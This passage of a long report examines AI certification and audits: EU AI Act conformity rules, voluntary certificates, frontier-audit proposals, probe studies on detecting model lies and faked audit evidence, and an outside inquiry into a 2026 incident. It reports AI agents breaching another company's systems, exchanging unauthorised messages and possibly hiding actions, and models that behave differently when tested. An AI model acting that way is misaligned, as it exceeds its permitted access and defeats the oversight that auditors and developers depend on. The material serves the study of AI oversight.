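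The stricter procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. It can look at the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own if the maker's are inadequate. If all other checks are not enough, it can ask for access to the model. Its certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products.

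| System | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit software | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The maker if it fully applies official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI with a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
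| Ordinary chatbots | Nobody | No such duty |

The European Commission's *Article 43* lets the maker choose any notified body, so this procedure repeats one weakness of Gujarat's old audits. But for biometric systems intended for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body.

The CE mark looks almost the same whoever did the assessment. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters, but few buyers are likely to know this. Someone who sees the mark on hiring software might well assume that an independent laboratory has tested it.

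Self-assessment under the Act is still stricter than the self-certification that TRUSTe accepted from websites. Authorities can demand the documentation and fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a maker saves €200,000 by skipping a proper assessment and authorities catch one offender in fifty, the fine has to exceed €10 million to make skipping unprofitable. A fine that large is possible for a large company, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two figures. A company with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000, so authorities would have to catch two offenders in three. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may deter a small company more than the fine does.

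The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the other seven Annex III areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have the capacity. Capacity is likely to be a constraint. The German testing company DEKRA announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) that in March it had become the first body accredited to certify biometric AI under the Act.

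### Missing standards and the postponement

Terms such as "appropriate" accuracy don't tell a maker exactly what is required. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a maker who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement.

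The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By that update, only one standard had been referenced in the Official Journal, and the rest were still in development.

The first finished standard, EN 18286, specifies a quality management system for AI providers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect for the purposes of the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The standard covers providers' procedures, and there is still no harmonised standard for how accurate or secure their systems should be.

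A maker can assess its own face recognition system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. If neither exists, it must go to a notified body. Finishing the missing standards will therefore reduce the outside checking that the law requires for biometric systems.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III areas and a year later for regulated products. In the amending regulation, EU lawmakers delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, citing late standards, slow progress by member states in setting up authorities, and the excessive costs of keeping the old dates. The delay seems reasonable for makers who could not have known what to comply with, but people who apply for a job or a loan before December 2027 won't benefit from these rules.

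Some systems will go unassessed for longer. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to release products just before the deadline and postpone major improvements afterwards. The exemption may not last long, because AI companies change their products often.

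### Where an ordinary chatbot falls

A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so it needs neither a conformity assessment nor a CE mark under the Act. Its maker must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can recognise it. These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Makers of generative systems already on sale by then had four more months to add the marking.

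Companies that develop the underlying models have separate duties, such as documenting the models. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models, and that companies can use a code of practice instead, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

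Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its maker's intended use. An app sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device and needs an assessment under medical device law. A general chatbot can give a user the same diagnosis without one, because its maker did not market it for diagnosis. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research the law but not the tools lawyers use for the same research. It also leaves out news answers and mathematical proofs. The Act therefore requires no conformity assessment for most of the answers people now rely on and can't check.

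An employer who adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can legally become the maker of a high-risk system. The chatbot company must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A clause in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer responsible for an assessment it lacks the information to do.

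### Three voluntary certificates

Because the Act leaves chatbots mostly unassessed, a company that wants to reassure users has to look elsewhere, for example to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor looks at who is responsible for AI risks, how the organisation assesses them, and what it does when something goes wrong. ISO doesn't certify anyone itself, so companies hire a certification body, which normally issues a three-year certificate and returns every year for a shorter audit. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

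The certificate covers a management system, and the company chooses which of its products and offices to include. The auditor checks whether the company measures errors and acts on the results, but the standard sets no maximum error rate, so two companies could both pass even if one's chatbot made five times as many errors as the other's.

In IEEE CertifAIEd, a scheme run by the engineering association IEEE, trained assessors examine the AI system itself against criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. An assessor might ask whether a bank can explain why its software refused a loan. A system could do well on all four criteria and still give many wrong answers, provided its errors were documented and didn't fall more heavily on one group. Papakonstantinou and colleagues regard the scheme as progress but say it is still unclear whether companies have enough reason to adopt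 it and whether it can work on a large scale.

The Digital Trust Label, which raised Swiss adults' trust in hypothetical AI systems, comes from the Swiss Digital Initiative foundation and the testing company SGS. It applies to a single digital service, such as an app. Of the three certificates, it is the only one designed mainly for the general public, though it doesn't show how often an AI is right.

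### A comparison of ten instruments

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared these three certificates with seven other instruments, including the AI Act, a safety benchmark and companies' internal tools. They rated each one strong, partial or none on impact, measurement, assurance, coverage of the system's life, market signal, credibility and legitimacy. Market signal means roughly whether buyers, regulators and the public can act on the result. The ratings for five of the ten on the first five qualities show the pattern:

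| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark for AI models | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

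Of the ten instruments, only the Digital Trust Label got a strong rating for market signal. Three got a partial rating and six got none. No instrument got a strong rating for impact, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

The Digital Trust Council, which published the comparison, favours certification, and the finding that buyers lack a usable signal supports its case. Some of the ratings are debatable. The comparison rates the AI Act as strong on assurance, though makers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 no credit as a market signal, though companies announce their certificates to customers. Several of the instruments it lists as having no market signal, such as a UNESCO recommendation, were never meant to inform buyers.

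A label rated as a strong market signal can also be misleading, because the rating reflects how easily people can use the label. The comparison did not test how many bad products each label keeps out.

### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a new kind of certificate based on what happens to people after a system comes into use. They distinguish a system's outputs from its outcomes. For a chatbot that advises patients whether to see a doctor, an output would be the share of test cases it gets right, and an outcome would be whether its users get treatment sooner or make fewer unnecessary visits.

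Companies would compete for tiers. The base tier would use evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit. Medicine provides the model, since it ranks expert opinion below observational studies and those below randomised trials. An independent body would examine the whole deployed system, including how staff use it, and publish results in a form that buyers could compare. (AI Assurance Levels, a separate proposal for frontier AI companies, grade the confidence that an audit can support.)

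Measuring outcomes is attractive because patients care about getting better and have no use for a company's risk register. But the evidence would be hard to get. Suppose 10% of patients currently get a diagnosis too late and a chatbot cuts that to 9%. A randomised trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the company might have replaced the model by the time the trial finished. Outcomes are easier to measure where the benefit is large and quick, as when a call-centre tool solves customers' problems on the first call.

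The proposal also borrows from LEED, a rating system for green buildings that awards credits for energy, water, materials and other qualities. A building can make up for a weak score in one area with a strong score in another. That works for buildings, but a tiered AI certificate would need a minimum for accuracy that no other strength could offset, because good documentation doesn't make up for wrong drug doses.

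### Old certificates, small companies and industry influence

Critics object that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards certify procedures rather than results. One reply is that procedures tend to change more slowly than models. A test of last year's chatbot may reveal little about this year's, while a company that had a working procedure for correcting errors probably still has it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also warn that the most capable systems can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Both points are good reasons to examine procedures as well as results, but neither makes up for the lack of an error rate.

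Certificates of results go out of date faster. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" but exempts changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment, so a maker could avoid reassessment by describing its future updates in advance. Some exemption is necessary, because a system that learns continuously would otherwise need a new assessment almost every day. Monitoring after sale should catch some of the resulting problems, but the maker does this monitoring itself.

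Cost is a greater worry for small companies. A $50,000 certificate would cost a company with 1,000 customers $50 per customer, but a company with a million customers only five cents per customer. NTIA, the US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, reported fears in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that compulsory certification would protect established companies from new competitors. OpenAI, by then an established company, had told the agency that it supported licensing for the most capable future models. That position could reflect concern about safety, commercial interest or both.

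The EU aims to make compliance cheaper for small and medium-sized companies by letting them use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and a simpler quality management system. Under the amending regulation, these changes must not reduce the level of protection. That will be difficult if the paperwork being cut contributed to protection, though some of it may not have.

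Industry can also influence the harmonised standards themselves, which largely determine what the law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people who draft AI standards or the minutes of their meetings. It also doubted that the Commission had ensured a balance of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*.

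The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no maladministration in a decision on 25 November. Two days later, the Ombudsman still announced a request for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether industry has weakened the standards. One reply to the complaint is that consumers had some representation. The consumer organisation ANEC helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

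Industry can influence certifiers too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to disclose conflicts of interest, submit to independent oversight and undergo regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts. These reviews resemble the rechecks in Gujarat and are probably the most useful of the three safeguards. They don't propose the other main change in Gujarat, which was to stop factories from choosing and paying their auditors.

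### Whether buyers would make certificates matter

Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry that companies will do no more than the legal minimum because they gain nothing by exceeding it. Tiers would reward further effort only if buyers paid more for a higher tier. Buyers may care more about price, speed or brand.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data, as a precedent for voluntary AI certificates. No law requires SOC 2, but they say large business customers began to demand a report before signing contracts, until suppliers had little choice but to get one. They give no figures to support this history. They expect purchasing departments, investors and insurers to demand AI certificates in the same way. Governments may also help. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for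 independent organisations to assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

SOC 2 shows how a voluntary standard can spread, but its spread doesn't show that it made data safer. Its adoption also depended on customers with bargaining power. A bank about to sign a million-dollar contract can insist on a report and pay someone to read it, while a person with a $20 chatbot subscription can do neither. That person might benefit from the bank's demands if both use the same product, but the bank will ask about its own concerns, such as confidentiality, and may not care how well the chatbot answers medical questions.

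### What a certificate tells someone about one answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and it says yes. The company's website displays an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the certificate covers the chatbot, she can infer that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI risks. The company has someone responsible for those risks and probably a procedure for handling reports of dangerous answers.

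She can't infer that the answer is correct or that anyone tested the chatbot on drug interactions. The company may also have changed the model since the auditor's last visit.

The certificate could still be weak evidence about the answer if well-managed companies make better chatbots. Suppose chatbots from well-managed companies get 4% of such questions wrong and those from other companies 8%. If 70% of certified companies and 50% of uncertified ones are well managed, the chance of a wrong answer is 5.2% with a certificate and 6% without.

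If a wrong answer would do her $1,000 worth of harm, her expected loss is $52 with the certificate and $60 without it. A call to a pharmacist takes perhaps $10 worth of her time, so she should call either way. The certificate would change her decision only if checking cost between $52 and $60.

A test result for the version she is using would help more. If pharmacists had asked it 1,000 questions about drug interactions and found 12 wrong answers, her expected loss would be about $12, barely enough to make the call worthwhile.

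## Proposals to audit frontier AI companies, and what auditors need to see

Pharmacists can test a chatbot on drug interactions without its maker's help, but they can't find out whether the company already knew about any wrong answers they find, whether it tests its systems as carefully as it says, or what it does with models it hasn't released. These questions matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors examine these companies from the inside.

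### Auditing the whole company

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would have secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as false medical information; theft of models or user data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI.

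A company can be dangerous even if the model that auditors test is safe. The model may refuse every harmful request in a test, but staff may be using a version without the refusals, or security may be so weak that a thief could copy the model and remove its safeguards. Auditors would therefore look at the company's computer security, its internal use of AI and how it decides whether to release a model, as well as testing the model itself.

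Outside checks fell well short of this in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues reviewed them. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and companies could influence what these evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published. Companies also often updated their systems without letting evaluators test the new versions.

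### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The levels do not rate the company, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company is careless.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, its reasoning traces and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
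| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also sample logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff from across the company | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The internals of every model, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
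| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware, with inspections at short notice | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says it tests every new model for the ability to help with cyberattacks and releases only those that pass. At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests on one model and read the company's policy. They could spot an obvious danger but would miss a gap between the policy and what staff do. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check its records to see whether staff had waited for the results before release. That could expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but not a hidden second model. At AAL-3, they would follow every major training run, which would make a secret model much harder to hide. At AAL-4, they would assume the company was trying to deceive them and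 check its hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be one that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon.

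The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is modest because it matches the best existing practice and would mainly bring other companies up to that standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call such a short engagement an audit. AAL-2 is a bigger step because auditors would base their conclusions on evidence they had gathered themselves. No detailed and widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet.

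### AVERI and its funding

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier AI companies. AVERI is a non-profit think tank that works on standards and plans some pilot audits, but it does not aim to become a regular auditor. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff and two years of work.

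AVERI accepts free use of AI models from frontier developers but not their money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered this free use, and that no single donor provides most of the institute's funding.

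The rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves some smaller ones. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier companies, who may own shares in those companies. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that wants audits to check compliance with its own standards. A developer could also withdraw its credits if AVERI criticised it. FAR.AI, a non-profit that works with AI developers, has a looser rule. It accepts their money but caps it at 10% of its annual revenue, according to its policy, *We are committed to transparency*.

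### How much access an audit needs

Companies worry that auditors will expose their secrets, so it matters how much auditors need to see. An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers. Deeper access might include the raw score behind each answer, then the model's hidden layers, where it does its intermediate calculations. An auditor with white-box access can see all of these internals.

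Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit. For each, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which they used as the measure of computing power.

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women for a loan, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

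The gap in approval rates between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by counting approvals. If the true rates are near 50%, 50 queries per group give a margin of error of about 20 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 5,000 queries per group.

The second audit looked for manipulated evidence. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, but the bank sends the auditor the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it approved. The researchers created such false answers for 1,500 small classifiers and made them look as confident as the real ones. They measured how often each probe gave a higher suspicion score to a random manipulated answer than to a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

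Probes given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of probe size or number of queries. Averaged across all probe sizes and query numbers, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The resulting average was still only about 0.69, so deeper access was necessary but far from sufficient. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

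In the third audit, probes tried to tell when a language model was lying. The researchers used four models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained the probes on up to 3,000 transcripts per model, in some of which the model had instructions to deceive. The average scores, on the same scale, were roughly these:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
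|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The last hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Further layers added almost nothing on average. The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, two models' scores were no better than guessing. More data often made these results worse, as did more access in some cases, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. This is a serious limitation because real auditors would be looking for lies that nobody has labelled.

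### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access, data and computing power together. In the table above, thirty times as many transcripts raise the score from 0.73 to 0.90, almost as much as access to one hidden layer does. A company that refuses to show its model's internals could therefore offer more transcripts instead. For Mistral, one of the four language models, extra data could fully make up for the missing layers.

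Accepting less access in exchange for more queries looks even better for a fairness audit, where queries matter more than access. But this works only if the company answers honestly, and the second simulation suggests that an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell whether it does. If the company falsifies its answers, thousands of queries might give the auditor a precise but wrong estimate of the gap. The auditor could avoid this by sending queries from ordinary customer accounts, so that the company doesn't know which answers to falsify.

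The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to real audits. The classifiers in the first two simulations had five inputs, and other methods might do better than these probes with the same resources. The simulations also left out documents and interviews, which would supply much of the evidence at AAL-2. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with access to a model's internals and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only black-box access missed.

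### Whether users get the model that passed

An audit is little help to users if the company later serves them a cheaper model. Two papers from 2026 test whether an auditor could detect the switch using only the model's outputs.

*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) tests a way to detect when a certified image generator has been swapped for another. During certification, the auditor collects about 110,000 of the generator's images and trains a program to recognise the faint traces the generator leaves in them. The auditor can then use the program to check whether a later image is consistent with that generator. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine images by mistake, the program detected swaps better than earlier methods, including swaps between similar versions. Stricter thresholds made checks on single images less reliable, but testing small batches restored most of the lost reliability.

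A single rejected image is still weak evidence of cheating. If one company in 100 swaps its generator and the program rejects 90% of images from a swapped generator, testing one image from each company would produce about as many false alarms as real detections. The program also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a hosted model is the certified one, using the short reasoning summaries that some chatbots show with their answers. The auditor gives each certified model a secret list of words and trains an add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. Suppose the listed words make up 40% of the words in genuine summaries and 25% in another model's. A 200-word summary would then contain about 80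 of them if it is genuine and 50 if it isn't, a difference about four times the normal random variation.

This method reliably detected swaps to a different family or size of model, but it worked less well when someone heavily rewrote the summary or imitated the pattern. It also checks only the summary, so a company could write the summary with the certified model and the answer with a cheaper one.

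Both methods need the company's cooperation at the start, and users must rely on an auditor to do the checking. Even when the company serves the certified model, the model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### Who can require an audit

An auditor invited by a company can see only what the company agrees to show. Several US states have passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress is considering more.

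| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers publish how they manage serious risks and report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Similar publication and reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | An independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and publication |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | State standards for auditors, and a register that anyone selling AI audits must join |
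| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A federal regulator, evaluations, and power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | The same, plus government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The same as FRONTIER, plus government evaluators inside companies |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on company disclosure and do not require an outside audit. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described their central requirement as making developers publish protocols for assessing and reducing risks and securing their models. The final laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, and Goyal and colleagues note that the 2026 security incident at OpenAI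 fell outside it. California is still working out how to implement SB 53, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine in *Trust but Verify*.

Illinois's law comes closest of the state laws to what Brundage and colleagues propose, because it requires audits and addresses auditors' access. California's two newer laws set rules for auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California also unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs.

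According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three federal measures would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some harm their models do to third parties, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

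The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. OpenAI backed compulsory outside reviews that September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support doesn't show that it would welcome a strict auditor, since a large company might simply prefer one federal audit to several different state ones.

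The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats, who lead all three efforts, won majorities in both chambers in November. That improves the bills' chances, but the president could still veto them.

The White House has moved faster. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This will increase the number of audits, but it doesn't guarantee that the auditors can see what matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already criticised the independent assessments in a White House accord on AI, asking who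 audits the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so could gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

### Trade secrets

A frontier company's model may be worth billions of dollars, and a leak could help criminals or foreign governments as well as competitors. But Brundage and colleagues say companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. AI auditors could work at the company's offices or on its laptops, and only a few would need to see the most sensitive material. Software might also help by hiding the model from the auditor and the test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that customers don't use.

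These controls protect the company better than they inform the public. The board would get the full report, while outsiders would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair and would have to trust the auditor's judgement about what it leaves out.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more with less risk of leaks, but they may become more dependent on the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

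### Too few auditors

An auditor of a frontier company needs to understand AI, computer security and corporate governance. Few people understand all three, and AI companies can offer them very high pay. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine accountants, security testers, AI safety researchers and academics. Such teams are probably feasible for a handful of companies, but annual audits would keep them busy. Krywko also reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

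Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditors further. Auditing firms are far smaller than the companies they would examine, so they may turn down the riskiest clients, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. But if the protection is too broad, it could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm that the audit should have prevented.

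Governments could do the audits instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, government audits could be faster and more independent than audits by a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI, so they favour private auditors under public supervision. For five companies, the case for a government team is strong if it can pay enough to recruit experts. The case weakens as the number of companies grows, or if the government is a major customer of the companies it audits.

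### Capture by the companies

The small number of frontier companies also makes it hard for private auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their fees as a possible threat to their independence. A firm that audited only five frontier companies, for equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need other work to bring that share below 10% or 15%, but consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict of interest.

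Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also want a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would handle accreditation and funding. This is closer to the payment rules that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat. Central funding removes much of the incentive to do bad work, whereas inspections may catch such work after it is done.

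### False reassurance

Even an honest audit can mislead people who expect too much from it. Financial auditors have struggled with this for decades, because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

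If auditors run 10,000 tests that resemble ordinary use and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million such questions a day, the model could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers daily, which readers would not learn from a headline saying only that it passed.

The AALs partly address this objection, since each level comes with a statement of what an audit can't detect. The levels should help insurers and large customers, who have staff to read such statements. Members of the public may see only a number, and some will assume a higher level means a safer company. Letting certificates lapse after material changes would at least stop companies from advertising old results.

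### Evidence on public trust

Nobody has yet tested whether audits of this kind would change public trust in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues point to cloud computing, where standard assurance reports helped businesses adopt the technology. The customers there were businesses, as with SOC 2, so the example is little evidence of how audits would affect trust among people who use a chatbot at home.

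There is some demand for audits. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI, Consumer Reports and other organisations told the Senate in a letter that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again" and that audits must be compulsory and independent (ARI, 2026). But these organisations follow AI policy closely, and the letter doesn't show that their members, or anyone else, would trust a company more after an audit.

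The experiments with certification labels offer only indirect evidence. In the German experiment, a TÜV certificate with a warning about its limits didn't raise trust. An honest AAL-1 summary would contain similar warnings and might have as little effect. An unfavorable report might have more effect, because people would learn something that companies don't normally advertise. If the criticism was justified, the resulting loss of trust would mean the audit had worked.

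## The outside inquiry into OpenAI's 2026 security incident

Under the proposals for frontier AI audits, auditors would visit on a schedule, with their access settled in advance. No such arrangement existed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.)

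Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. AI executives soon demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report after its own review, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Goyal and colleagues call the researchers' inquiry the sole external investigation. The security company CrowdStrike also helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

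### What OpenAI agreed to

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry. On 29 July, the three researchers agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

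The agreement left out three topics METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had been careless, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust the company.

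OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either.

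METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but this covered a cost of the inquiry and gave the researchers no income.

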